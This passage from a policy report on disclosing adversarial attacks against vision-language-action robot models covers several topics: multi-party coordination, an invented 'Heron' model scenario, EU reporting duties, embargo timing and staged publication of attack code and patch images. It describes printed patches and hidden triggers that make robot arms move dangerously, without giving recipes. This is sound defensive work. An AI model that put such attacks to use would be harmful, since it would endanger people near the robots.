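The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, addresses such cases in its *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure*. The guidelines call companies that supply a component upstream vendors, and companies that build it into something else downstream vendors. They recommend that companies establish contacts in both directions before a flaw is found, keep everyone informed of the schedule, prepare for the flaw to become public early, and bring in a coordinator when the finder and vendors cannot manage the case themselves. The developer of an open model could follow most of this advice, but would struggle to establish downstream contacts because it may not be able to find out who uses the model.

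CERT/CC has designed a protocol for multi-party disclosure called Vultron. FIRST's guidelines describe good conduct, whereas Vultron defines exactly what the participants should keep track of, in enough detail that their computer systems could exchange the information. Allen Householder's 2022 report *Designing Vultron* divides a case into three parts:

- **The report.** Each participant records whether it has received the report, judged it valid or invalid, accepted it for work, put it off or closed it.
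- **The embargo.** The participants share a record of whether somebody has proposed an embargo, whether it is in force, whether they are revising it and whether it has ended.
- **The flaw.** The record shows whether each vendor knows about the flaw, has a fix ready and has seen the fix deployed. It also shows whether the public knows, whether anyone has published a working attack and whether attackers have used it.

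Separate records are useful because companies move at different speeds. In the Ripple20 case, Treck had a fix ready in March while Toshiba was still investigating in August. A single status for the whole case, whether "fixed" or "unfixed", would have been misleading.

Vultron would need to change to handle adversarial attacks. It tracks each vendor from awareness to a fix and then to deployment, and a model developer could remain at "aware" for years. Integrators that had slowed their robots would have the same status as those that had ignored the report. A coordinator could solve this by recording compensating controls as well as fixes, for example "speed limit tested" and "speed limit in use".

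### One report for many recipients

A finder may also have to notify several developers, as with *SABER*'s edited instructions. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, those of coordinators such as CERT/CC and CISA, and public databases of AI incidents. Eight of them coordinate across organisations after they receive a report.

The situation is worse than that number suggests, because AI developers do not pass reports on to competitors by default. Finders have to file a separate report with each company, and the forms differ widely. OpenAI's security form has seven fields, while the one for MITRE's ATLAS project has 53. Only three of the systems accept anonymous reports. Many AI researchers did not know they could report to coordinators such as CERT/CC.

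FLARE-AI is the group's attempt to replace all this with a single form. It works in three steps:

1. The finder answers a few questions that classify the flaw, including whether it has already caused harm and whether somebody could use it maliciously. The form then shows only the questions that apply. Six are compulsory.
2. The program turns the answers into a report in a standard format that other organisations' software can read. The finder can simply download it, and FLARE-AI keeps no copy by default.
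3. If the finder wants to send it, the program suggests recipients from a list of dozens of developers, security agencies, coordinators and databases. Naming a model in the report adds its developer to the suggestions. One submission then goes to everyone the finder has chosen.

Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations, including NVIDIA, Google and Hugging Face. Several recipients have agreed to connect their own systems. The team has not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

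FLARE-AI would save a finder a good deal of work in reporting a general technique that affects six developers. It would help much less when forty integrators use the same base model, because its list consists mainly of AI companies and security bodies and is unlikely to include a firm that puts robot arms on packing lines. Longpre and colleagues leave for future work the problem of flaws that spread through fine-tuning.

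### Three routes for the same finding

An example with invented figures makes it easier to judge whom to notify. Suppose a company has released an open model called Heron, and 40 integrators have fine-tuned it for their own robots. The company knows the 12 that pay for support, but the other 28 downloaded the weights and never made contact. The 12 known integrators supplied 600 of the 1,000 Heron robots in use. A finder discovers a printed patch that makes a Heron arm swing away from its task, and confirms that it works on the base model and two fine-tuned ones. Retraining Heron would take six months, but any integrator that hears of the problem can set a lower speed limit within a week. The finder plans to publish after 90 days.

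**The developer only.** The finder writes to Heron's maker, which confirms the attack and starts to retrain the model. If the maker tells nobody else, all 40 integrators learn about the patch when the finding is published, at the same time as potential attackers, and none of the 1,000 robots has a new speed limit by then. This route is the simplest for the finder, who deals with only one company, and few people could leak the attack. But secrecy does little good here because the retrained model won't be ready until three months after publication.

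**The developer and the known integrators.** The developer forwards the finder's report and test kit to its 12 customers. If all of them act, 600 robots have a lower speed limit well before publication. The remaining 28 integrators, with 400 robots, are not notified. They probably need help most, since they have no support contract and may be small. The finder also has to trust the developer to forward the report promptly and without playing it down. A finder who already knows some integrators can write to them directly instead of relying on the developer.

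**A coordinator that notifies in stages.** The finder sends the report to the developer and a coordinator together. The coordinator could then proceed like this:

1. In the first two weeks, it confirms the attack with the developer and agrees on the test kit and the recommended controls.
2. It sends both to the 12 known integrators and asks each of them who else uses Heron, including companies that sell the same robots under other names. Suppose this produces five more integrators.
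3. After a month, it sends a shorter notice through national security teams, robot trade associations and the site that hosts Heron's weights. The notice names the model and the affected versions and asks anyone who has built a robot on them to get in touch. It does not describe the patch. Suppose nine more integrators reply and receive the kit.
4. At publication, the advisory goes to everyone else.

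The coordinator has now reached 26 of the 40 integrators. If the 14 new ones supplied 200 robots, 800 of the 1,000 get a speed limit in time.

That may well be optimistic. JSOF and its partners had clear answers for only about a sixth of the listed vendors when they published. If the 28 unknown integrators responded to the search at that rate, the coordinator would find about five of them and reach 17 integrators instead of 12. Most of the work would have gone into finding those five.

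| | Developer only | Developer and known integrators | Coordinator in stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrators warned before publication | 0 of 40 | 12 of 40 | 17 to 26 of 40 |
| Robots with a speed limit by then | 0 | 600 | More than 600, and 800 in the better case |
| Work for the finder | One company to deal with | A little more, unless the developer refuses to forward the report | Moderate, as the coordinator does most of the searching |
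| Main weakness | The companies that can act do not hear | The unknown integrators do not hear | Slow, and a leak is more likely with so many recipients |

For a model with open weights, the staged route is the best of the three. It warns the known integrators almost as early as if the developer had forwarded the report, and it includes a search for the others. The coordinator's involvement also makes the request somewhat more credible to small integrators, which might otherwise ignore a stranger's warning, as Nottinghamshire Police did.

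The finder may not get a coordinator, however, because a flaw with no patch and no CVE number may look like a poor use of CERT/CC's time. The finder can still notify the developer and the known integrators, ask them who else uses Heron, and post a request for other users to come forward. The known integrators should not have to wait while the finder looks for a coordinator.

Notifying only the developer is enough when it runs the model in the cloud, since it can reach every customer. When the problem is a hidden trigger in one released file, the developer and the site that hosts the file are sensible first contacts, but integrators that already have the file still need a warning.

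A finder in the European Union can also report to a national coordinator. Under the NIS2 Directive, each member state names one of its computer security incident response teams (CSIRTs) to coordinate disclosure. These teams take reports from anyone, anonymously on request, and their tasks include identifying the companies concerned and managing flaws that affect several of them. As JPCERT/CC showed with Elmic, a national team may get an answer from a local company that has stopped replying to a foreign one.

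### Reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act

EU law does not require a finder to tell anybody, but it places duties on robot makers, mostly through the Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847). The Act covers nearly all products with software that can connect to a device or network, although medical devices and cars have their own rules.

Since 11 September 2026, Article 14 of the act has required manufacturers to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They report it to the national coordinating CSIRT and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a shared platform. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a corrective or mitigating measure becoming available. They must also inform the affected users. These duties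 also cover robots sold before the act came into force.

A vulnerability counts as actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. The Heron patch would not meet this test as long as it had been used only in simulation and on the finder's own robot arm. If somebody stuck the patch to a conveyor belt in a customer's factory, the integrator that made the robot would have 24 hours to report it after finding out. The deadline for the final report also runs from when a mitigating measure becomes available, so an integrator probably could not delay that report by arguing that no fix for the model exists.

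A second duty, in Article 13, requires a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component of its product, including an open-source one, to report it to whoever makes or maintains the component. If the manufacturer has written a fix, it must share that too. This duty applies from 11 December 2027, along with most of the act.

The component rule would help Heron's developer learn about attacks that integrators discover, but it only sends information upstream. It doesn't require the developer to search for the 28 unknown integrators downstream. An integrator could partly make up for this by naming the base model and its version in its report, which would show the authorities that other companies' robots may be affected. The act also requires manufacturers to keep a software bill of materials, but they don't have to publish it. It only has to cover top-level components, so it could easily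 omit a visual encoder inside a base model.

### Whether a model attack is a vulnerability in EU law

The Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw of a product that a cyber threat can exploit. This definition is broader than the CVE Program's, has no general exclusion for physical attacks, and does not require that a fix exist. A robot that swings its arm when it sees a printed pattern has a susceptibility, in the ordinary sense of the word, that somebody can exploit.

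The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) supports this reading. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist attacks on AI-specific vulnerabilities, and its examples include inputs designed to make a model err. It would be odd if the same input exploited a vulnerability under the AI Act but not under the Cyber Resilience Act. The two laws are also linked, because certain high-risk AI products can satisfy the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement by meeting those of the Cyber Resilience Act.

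It is less clear whether the Cyber Resilience Act covers the base model as a separate item. The act describes software as computer code, whereas a file of weights consists of numbers that a program loads, so a developer could argue that weights on their own are neither a product nor a component. The act also largely exempts open-source software that its developer does not supply commercially. An integrator cannot rely on either argument, because its finished robot is plainly a product, and would be unwise to treat a patch attack as outside the act merely because the fault lies in the model.

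### The AI Act and the Machinery Regulation

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, such as a death, serious harm to someone's health or serious damage to property. A successful test on a finder's own robot is not such an incident. The rule may not cover many robots either, because the act's original text treats AI in machinery as high-risk when it is a safety component that needs an outside assessment. A VLA that picks up boxes is not obviously such a component, especially if a separate controller enforces the speed limits.

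For AI built into regulated products, these duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028 at the latest, and EU lawmakers have also been reconsidering how the act should overlap with machinery law. Under either timetable, the duties did not bind robot makers in 2026.

The Machinery Regulation (Regulation 2023/1230), which applies from 20 January 2027, requires a machine's control system to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that could lead to a hazardous situation. The regulation has no procedure for reporting vulnerabilities, but a manufacturer that has reason to believe a machine it has sold breaks the rules must correct it immediately, and must inform the national authorities if the machine endangers health or safety.

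This duty can apply before any attack takes place, so a finder's report could trigger it. If an integrator runs the Heron test kit it was sent and sees its own arm swing at full speed into a space where people work, it would struggle to call such an attack unforeseeable, because researchers have published patch attacks on VLAs since at least 2025. A speed limit that makes the movement harmless might be enough to correct the problem. An integrator that ran the test and did nothing would be in a much weaker position.

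| Duty | Applies from | What triggers it | Would a patch tested only by the finder trigger it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, report to authorities | 11 September 2026 | Active exploitation of a vulnerability, or a severe security incident | No |
| Cyber Resilience Act, report to the component's maker | 11 December 2027 | A manufacturer identifies a vulnerability in a component | Probably, once the manufacturer confirms it, if model weights count as a component |
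| AI Act, report of a serious incident | August 2027 at the earliest for AI in regulated products | Death, serious harm or similar damage involving a high-risk system | No |
| Machinery Regulation, correction and notice to authorities | 20 January 2027 | Reason to believe that a machine breaks the rules, with notice if it endangers health or safety | Possibly, if the manufacturer's own robot makes a dangerous movement |

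## Setting an embargo and choosing what to publish

An embargo protects robots only if someone uses the time to make them safer. During the embargo, operators who have not heard about the attack leave their robots unchanged, and an attacker may learn of it through a leak or discover it independently. For many attacks on robot models, no patch is expected whose release could mark the end of the embargo, so the finder has to weigh the risks of waiting against those of publishing.

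### The customary periods

CERT/CC announced its 45-day rule in October 2000. According to Government Technology, the rule was meant to balance the public's need to know about flaws against vendors' need for time to respond. The 45 days were therefore a compromise rather than a measurement of how long repairs take. CERT/CC still follows the rule by default, but may move the date if attackers are already using the flaw, if the threat is unusually serious or trivial, or if the fix requires changing an established technical standard.

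Google's Project Zero, a team that searches widely used software for flaws, allowed vendors longer. From 2021 it gave them 90 days to write a patch. If they met the deadline, it waited another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users had time to install the patch. Many finders adopted the 90-day deadline, including tokay0 in the Shark vacuum case. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, allows 120 days.

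On 13 November 2026 Project Zero dropped the extra 30 days, which had made sense only if attackers needed time to work out a flaw from its patch. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explains that attackers with AI tools can now do this almost immediately, and that several people are more likely to find the same bug. Project Zero now publishes 90 days after reporting a flaw to the vendor, whether or not the flaw has been patched. This period will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028.

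Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced a similar change three days later. For flaws that Anthropic reports from January 2027, vendors will have 30 days if the severity is high or critical and 45 days otherwise. The company will negotiate a longer schedule for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure. Many factory robots would probably qualify.

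Software maintainers had already noticed the duplication. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) quotes Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, complaining of "enormous duplication" among reports to the project's security list. Lang (2026), an engineer at the software company Red Hat, had seen independent groups report the same flaw while it was still under embargo. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimated that Samba, a file-sharing program, received more than one report for perhaps a third of its valid security bugs.

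These are impressions, and they all concern written code, not trained models. A duplicate report also doesn't show that anyone has used the flaw in an attack. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports a count by the security company VulnCheck for the first half of 2026, in which attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI. That is 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general. But among the flaws that attackers did use, the median time from disclosure to the first confirmed attack fell from 120 days to 80 within a year.

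Before Project Zero changed its policy, it consulted the vendors that receive most of its reports. They worried that a sudden cut to the deadline would expose users to unfixed flaws. They also worried that it might push vendors to fix flaws with deadlines before more serious ones, or lead vendors that could not meet the deadline to stop trying. The last objection is strong for robots, because many small makers are not yet set up to handle reports.

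### The economics of a deadline

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models an embargo in which a public body sets a protected period and the vendor then decides when to release a patch. The vendor pays the full cost of working quickly but bears only part of its customers' losses from attacks, so it typically releases the patch later than would be best for society. The public body can correct this by shortening the protected period, because delay then costs the vendor more.

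Two extensions of the model are relevant to robots. In the first, a longer period did not always produce a better patch. In the second, the best period was shorter when some users could protect themselves with a workaround, such as a speed limit on a robot arm, because publication would help those users at once. In the model, workarounds can also increase total losses, because users who have one add to the losses of those who do not. A factory can fence off its robot arm, but a household with a similar robot may have no equivalent.

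Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) tested the effect of publicity in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, using records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a public database of flaws. On any given day, a vendor that had not yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to release one once the flaw was public. For example, a vendor with a 1% chance of releasing its patch each day would take 100 days on average, while a vendor with a 2.5% chance would take 40. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source vendors were quicker than others.

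The effect may differ in size now, because the data come from the early 2000s, but its direction fits recent robot cases such as the Shark vacuums, which SharkNinja fixed a week after publication. However, the study measured when vendors released patches, not when users installed them. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, describes an "upstream patch gap", in which a component's supplier has a fix but the companies that use the component in their products have not passed the fix on. Retraining a base model would leave the same gap at every integrator.

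Publishing a working attack seems to have a worse effect than publishing a warning. Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute analysed 473 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reports that releasing exploit code before the patch gave criminals a head start and did not make companies treat the problem as more urgent. If both studies are right, a finder can put useful pressure on a vendor by announcing a flaw, but releasing a ready-made attack with the announcement mostly adds danger.

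Public pressure cannot get a developer to fix a vulnerability that nobody knows how to fix. Publicity about an adversarial patch is more likely to prompt action from integrators and operators, who can add a speed limit or a barrier without waiting for the developer.

### When to stop waiting

It makes sense to extend an embargo only while the added protection exceeds the expected harm from leaks, rediscovery and uninformed operators. The finder can check this month by month. Let *P* be the number of robots that private notice will protect during the coming month, and *U* the number whose operators could protect them but will hear nothing until publication. Let *p* be the chance that an attacker learns of the attack during that month. Another month is worthwhile if

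(1 − p)P > pU.

The left side is the number of robots that will be safe by the time of publication if the attack stays secret until then. The right side is the number left exposed without warning if it does not. The severity of the attack would multiply both sides equally, so it drops out. Silvanovich ignores severity in setting deadlines for the related reason that it does not affect whether attackers will find a flaw.

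Leaks are the easier part of *p* to calculate. Suppose each party that knows about the attack has a 2% chance of leaking it during a 90-day embargo, and that the leaks are independent. The chance of at least one leak among *n* parties is

1 − 0.98ⁿ,

which is about 10% for 5 parties and 64% for 50. The 2% is an assumption, and there is too little evidence to replace it with a measurement. In the Go2 case the embargo leaked although the finders had given their report to only one company. If leaks tend to happen together, for example because several integrators share a contractor, the chance of at least one is somewhat lower than the formula gives.

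For rediscovery there is some evidence in the dates of published research. Between October 2025 and October 2026, at least six papers presented new patch attacks on VLAs:

- October 2025: EDPA, from Xu, Koh and colleagues, in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*
- November 2025: UPA-RFAS, from Lu and colleagues
- May 2026: VLA-Hijack, from Fu and colleagues
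- June 2026: an attack that needs only the opening moments of a robot's task, from Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*
- August 2026: the natural-looking patches from Han and colleagues
- October 2026: the attack through a model's ancestor, from Pang and colleagues

EDPA and UPA-RFAS are very similar. Both search for a patch that pushes the model's internal representation of the image far from that of the clean image, and both disrupt the match between the image and the instruction. The two groups worked in different countries and published about a month apart, so neither is likely to have copied the other. Lu and colleagues presented theirs as the first transferable patch attack of its kind.

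The other papers are less clearly rediscoveries, because they use different methods and partly build on earlier work. If only the one close repeat counts, the rate is one a year, and the chance of a rediscovery within 90 days is 1 − e^(−0.25), or 22%. If all five later papers count, the chance is 71%. The 22% figure applies better to a specific attack, and the 71% figure to a general idea. Neither includes people who find an attack and keep it secret, as an attacker would.

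| Parties that know | Chance of a leak in 90 days | Chance of a leak or a rediscovery, at one rediscovery a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 30% |
| 14 | 25% | 41% |
| 28 | 43% | 56% |
| 50 | 64% | 72% |

### The rule applied to Heron

Forty integrators have built Heron, the invented open model, into 1,000 robots. The finder and coordinator first notify the developer and the 12 known integrators, who supplied 600 of the robots and can set a speed limit within a week. Fourteen parties then know about the attack, counting the developer and the coordinator. The chance of a leak or rediscovery within a month is about 16%. Waiting a month protects an expected 0.84 × 600, or about 500, robots and leaves an expected 0.16 × 400, or about 65, exposed without warning, so the finder should clearly wait.

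Suppose the search for other integrators then finds 14 more, who supplied 200 robots in total and set speed limits on them during the second month. Twenty-eight parties now know, and the monthly chance that the embargo fails rises to 24%. Waiting the second month protects about 150 robots and puts about 50 at risk, so it is still worthwhile. By the third month, the search is finding almost no new integrators. If it finds one more, with 10 robots, waiting protects about 8 robots and puts about 46 at risk, so the finder should publish after about 60 days instead of the 90 originally planned.

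The result depends heavily on how well the search goes. If it finds only five integrators, with about 70 robots between them, the comparison for the second month is 57 robots against 63, which is close enough that the finder could reasonably publish after 30 days. The rediscovery rate matters less, since even at five rediscoveries a year, the first two months of the embargo are still worthwhile in the better case.

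The rule is crude. It favours publishing too early because it treats one person quietly discovering the attack as being as dangerous as full publication. It also favours waiting too long because it ignores the possibility that an attacker knew from the beginning. Its main use is to make the finder ask who will be safer in a month's time. Heron's retrained model is six months away, so waiting for it is no reason to hold the announcement once the speed limits are in place.

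### Different findings, different embargoes

For a flaw in the software around the model, most of the protection comes on the day the maker releases a fix. Ninety days is a sensible limit for robot firmware because the maker has to test the fix on physical machines. For a cloud service, 30 to 45 days should be enough because the maker can repair the flaw for every customer at once. The changes of 2026 also apply most directly to software flaws. For instance, LeRobot's code is public, so an AI tool that finds a missing login check for one researcher can probably find it for another.

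With a hidden trigger, *p* is close to 1 from the start, because an attacker planted the trigger. The finder should name the affected file as soon as the hosting site has withdrawn it. Anthropic allows seven days for any flaw that attackers are already exploiting, which seems a good upper limit here too. It is harder to decide whether to describe the object that sets off the trigger. A public description would help operators keep the object away from their robots, but it would also let any visitor bring one in. The finder could tell integrators privately and hold back the public description for the few weeks they need to rebuild.

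For an attack made for one open model, as in the Heron case, an embargo of 30 to 60 days is usually enough. A longer embargo is easier to justify if the weights are closed, because making an adversarial patch from the model's outputs alone takes a great many queries, which makes rediscovery less likely. If the developer also runs the model in the cloud, it is the only company that has to know, and it can protect every customer when the retrained model is ready. The finder might allow six months for that. The embargo should still have a fixed end date, because without one the developer can postpone the work indefinitely.

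There is no complete list of companies to warn about a general technique, and the dates above suggest that another group will probably publish something similar within months. About 30 days' private notice to the developers of the tested models is a reasonable courtesy. It gives them time to prepare a response and correct errors in the results.

The rule gives no answer when there is neither a fix nor a practical control, as may be true of a delivery robot on a public pavement. Nobody becomes safer during the embargo, though it would slow some attackers, and operators could do little if they knew. But a city deciding whether to allow the robots, or a company about to buy them, could still use the information to refuse them. The finder should therefore announce the weakness and withhold the means of exploiting it.

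### Publishing in stages

A finder can publish different parts of a disclosure at different times. For an adversarial patch, the parts are the existence of the weakness, the success rates, the method, the code that makes the patch, and the finished image. Operators mostly need the first two and advice on controls. Releasing those early reduces *U*, the number of robots whose operators could act but have not heard about the weakness, without helping an attacker much.

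Project Zero has tried a limited form of this. From July 2025 it announced each report within a week, naming the vendor and product and giving the dates of the report and the deadline (Schneier on Security, *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, 2025). Bruce Schneier, the security expert who writes the blog, had mixed feelings about it. A more recent case gives some reason for doubt. Madhavapeddy reports in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (2026) that within minutes of his proposing a public fix for a flaw in a piece of web software, somebody was testing his server for that exact flaw. He then found that his AI agents could discover the exploit when he told them only roughly what it concerned.

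A hint that a flaw exists helps an attacker less when the flaw is in the robot model than when it is in the software around the model. Researchers have already published patch attacks on several VLAs, so an attacker gains little from hearing that Heron is vulnerable to one. The attacker still has to compute the patch, and could have tried that without the announcement. A hint about a software flaw may be enough for an attacker to find it, so the finder should normally say nothing in public until the fix is out.

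For an open model in commercial use, such as Heron, a reasonable schedule would be:

| What comes out | Main benefit | Added help to an attacker | Suggested time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weakness, the affected versions and the controls | Lets unknown integrators and operators act | Little | About day 30, once the known integrators have the test kit |
| Success rates, including those for a harmless picture | Show operators how serious the problem is | Little, though they point to the weakest model | With the first announcement |
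| The method | Lets other researchers build and test defences | Moderate if it is new, little if it follows published recipes | About day 60 |
| The code | Lets others reproduce the results cheaply | Large, especially for an unskilled attacker | About day 90, or earlier for an old research model |
| The finished image | Lets an integrator test its robots | Very large, since anyone can print it | Privately, to integrators and researchers who need it |

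The 30 days between publishing the method and the code follow Anthropic's new practice for software of waiting 30 days after a patch is available before sharing full technical details. Since there is no patch to install here, the time would be used to set and test the controls.

The test kit complicates this schedule because it contains the finished image. If any of the 28 recipients leaks its kit, an attacker gets a ready-to-print patch. The coordinator can reduce that risk by sending the kit only to companies that have confirmed they use Heron and sending everyone else the notice without it.

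### Whether to release the code and the image

When CERT/CC introduced its 45-day rule, it said it would publish flaws but continue to withhold exploits, reasoning that few people benefit from exploits compared with the number whom attackers can harm with them. Project Zero disagreed. Willis (2021) acknowledged concerns that releasing technical details quickly could lead to opportunistic attacks, but argued from the team's experience that the details helped defenders more than attackers.

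Researchers have good reasons to share code. A written description of an attack often leaves out settings that decide whether it works, and other groups cannot confirm a surprising result without them. Researchers also need strong attacks to test defences. Xu and colleagues used their own attack to retrain OpenVLA's visual encoder, and the model's average failure rate under attack fell by about 34%. Its failure rates under two patch attacks from the 2025 study by Wang, Han and colleagues also fell, by 19% and 36%. If nobody had been able to reproduce those older attacks, there would be no evidence that the defence worked against attacks other than the one used in training.

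This argument is much weaker for the finished image, because researchers can compute their own, as Wang and colleagues at the University of Arizona did to test their joint check. An image made for a model in commercial use mainly helps people who want to test or attack that model, and the finder can give it to the testers privately.

Withholding the patch image has little effect if the code is public and the weights are open, because an attacker with a suitable computer can run the code and produce an equivalent patch. It still has some value because it stops people who lack the skill or equipment to do that. Project Basecamp's ready-made modules were dangerous precisely because they required no understanding of the controller. But a finder who is seriously worried about the image should also withhold the code for the same model. Releasing a version of the code that works on OpenVLA in simulation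 would let other researchers check most of the claims.

Current practice is much less cautious. Lu and colleagues link to their public code at the end of their abstract. Xu and colleagues' project page shows the patches they made for OpenVLA, for a faster variant of OpenVLA, and for π0. Such images may be too small or distorted to work when printed, but a finder should not assume so without testing them.

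Conference rules leave researchers to decide much about embargoes and what to publish. In its 2024 call for papers, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, said that notifying vendors 45 to 90 days before publication was consistent with authors' ethical obligations, and that longer periods should be exceptional. NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, encourages authors to release code but does not require it. It asks authors, in a checklist, about safeguards for data and models with a high risk of misuse, but the checklist does not set a period for private notice. Many VLA attacks are published at machine learning, vision and robotics venues, where authors may never come across the security community's rule.

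An ethics statement may not show whether the developer was notified. *Attention-Guided Patch-Wise Sparse Adversarial Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), which alters the camera's image inside the computer instead of using a printed patch, notes in its ethics statement that all the experiments took place in simulation and that nobody should use the method maliciously, but it does not mention telling a developer. Conferences could easily ask authors whether and when they notified the developers of the models they attacked. Reviewing takes months, so authors who sent the notice when they submitted the paper would often lose no time, provided they did not post the paper online first.

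### When an embargo ends early

An embargo should end early if someone uses the attack against a real robot, if the details become public, or if the developer and integrators are ready ahead of time. Silvanovich allows for all three, although a separate Google policy covers flaws already under attack. An attack on a robot in the EU would also start the integrator's legal reporting deadlines.

The best-known broken embargo covered Spectre and Meltdown, two groups of processor flaws that let a program read data it should not be able to reach. Jann Horn of Project Zero reported them to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017, and the companies agreed to publish on 9 January 2018. Seven months was far longer than Project Zero's usual limit, and Silvanovich still lists the two flaws among its rare exceptions. The fixes required coordinated changes to processors, operating systems and cloud services.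 Meanwhile, other researchers, including a group at Graz University of Technology, found the flaws independently.

The secret leaked largely through work on the fix. Linux developers write their code in public, and outsiders noticed that they were making an unusually large and hurried change to how the system protects its memory. In late December an AMD engineer explained in a public message why the company's processors did not need the change, which gave readers a good idea of the flaw. The Register, a technology news site, published a report on 2 January 2018. The companies released their own accounts the next day, six days early.

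Intel had not told US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team, and CERT/CC had also been outside the embargo, so both were unprepared to advise the public. CERT/CC's first notice recommended replacing the processor, which was impractical for nearly everyone, and it soon changed the advice to installing updates. Excluding the two coordinators removed two possible sources of leaks but made the first public advice worse.

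Preparing defenses for a robot model could reveal an attack in the same way. If Heron's developer released new weights and mentioned training on images with printed patches, or if a dozen integrators lowered their speed limits in the same week, a careful observer could guess the reason. The finder and coordinator should therefore have an announcement ready from the first week, with controls that an integrator has already tested. If only the existence of the attack leaks, they can publish the announcement and keep the code and image private. If the image leaks, they should also release the method, because attackers will already have something more useful and defenders will need to know how the attack works.

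## Writing an advisory that robot operators can act on

Many operators first hear of an attack when the advisory comes out. They need to learn from it whether their robots are at risk and what they can do that day. CISA's usual form works fairly well when the fix is a software update. But there may be no update that stops an adversarial patch, and the same wrong movement can be a nuisance on one robot and break someone's leg on another, so most of the form's fields have to change.

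### A real advisory, field by field

Universal Robots makes robot arms that can work close to people. Vera Mens of Claroty found a flaw in PolyScope 5, the software that runs them. Its Dashboard Server passed text from the network to the operating system without filtering out commands, so anyone who could reach the server could run code on the robot's controller without logging in. The table compares the entries in CISA's 14 May advisory, *Universal Robots Polyscope 5* (2026), with what an operator would need to know about an attack on a model.

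| Field | Entry for PolyScope 5 | Entry for a model attack |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | An attacker could bypass the login and run code | The wrong movement an attacker could cause |
| Affected products | Versions before 5.25.1 | Versions of the base model, and each known descendant with its test result |
| Type of weakness | CWE-78, command injection | CWE-1039, adversarial inputs |
| Severity | 9.8, critical | The physical consequence, followed by a score |
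| Known attacks | None reported to CISA | The same, and whether the code or image is public |
| Remedy | Install version 5.25.1 | What to do now, and whether anyone is retraining the model |
| Recommended practices | Firewalls, secure remote access, care with emails | Controls around the robot |
| Where used | Critical manufacturing, worldwide | Kinds of robot and workplace |
| Credit and history | Vera Mens, first version | The same, with the date the developer was notified |
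| Attacker access | **No field of its own**, only codes in the severity score | What the attacker must place, know or reach |
| Conditions tested | **No field** | Patch size, camera, lighting, tasks, and whether the robot was real |
| Success rate | **No field** | Failures and number of trials, with the patch and with a harmless picture |

A PolyScope user has to check only one version number, but a robot built on Heron may have another name and its own version numbering. The advisory should therefore list the trade names of every robot known to contain the model and state which have been tested. AI developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know a model's version and how people access it, for example through a website or another company's product. Most reporting systems collect only the model's name, so whoever drafts the advisory will often have to ask the finder for the rest.

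Universal Robots' own notice, *CVE-2026-8153* (2026), is more useful on access. It explains that an attack works only if the Dashboard Server is switched on and the attacker can reach its network port. The equivalent details for an adversarial patch would be how large the printed patch must be, how close to the camera it must be, and whether a visitor could put it there. The manager of a locked robot cell could then reasonably decide that the risk was small.

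Neither notice mentions how a hijacked arm could harm a person. In SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes Industrial Robot Fleets to Hacking*, Mens says that the mildest outcome is complete control of one robot, which may endanger people. Omitting this risk is a gap even for ordinary software flaws in robots, and a worse one for a model attack, where all the harm comes from the robot's movement.

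The recommended measures differ too. Universal Robots tells customers who cannot update to turn off the Dashboard Server if they don't use it, or to accept connections only from trusted computers. These are the specific alternatives to patching that Wightman wanted. CISA links to the company's notice, but its own text gives only general advice, including a warning about links in unsolicited emails. None of these measures would stop an attack that uses a printed image.

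An advisory should also describe how an attack would look to factory staff. Dragos reports that 30% of its incident cases began with operational problems the owner could not explain, and that 82% of organisations had no clear criteria for when to investigate such a problem as a possible attack. If an attack makes a robot repeatedly miss a box, staff may think the robot needs servicing. The advisory could include a sentence asking them to photograph the scene before they tidy it.

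Promptfoo's *Embodied Cross-Modal Misalignment* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI weaknesses, is about the closest existing thing to an advisory on a robot model. It summarises the attacks on OpenVLA by Yan and colleagues. The entry gives a 100% failure rate for a patch on the robot's arm, but no number of trials and no severity rating. It lists fine-tuned versions of OpenVLA as affected without naming them. A researcher could use the entry, but it gives a factory manager no immediate steps to take, because its remedies (retraining, filtering instructions and checking the model's internal consistency) require a developer or a skilled integrator.

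### Why CVSS fits badly

A wrong movement is closest to a loss of integrity, one of the three kinds of loss that CVSS measures, although the attacker has not altered any data. The current version of the standard, FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), also has no good category for how the attack reaches the robot. "Physical" means that the attacker touches or manipulates the system, which someone who leaves a sticker on a table has not done. "Local" is for attackers who use the machine's keyboard or trick a user into opening a file.

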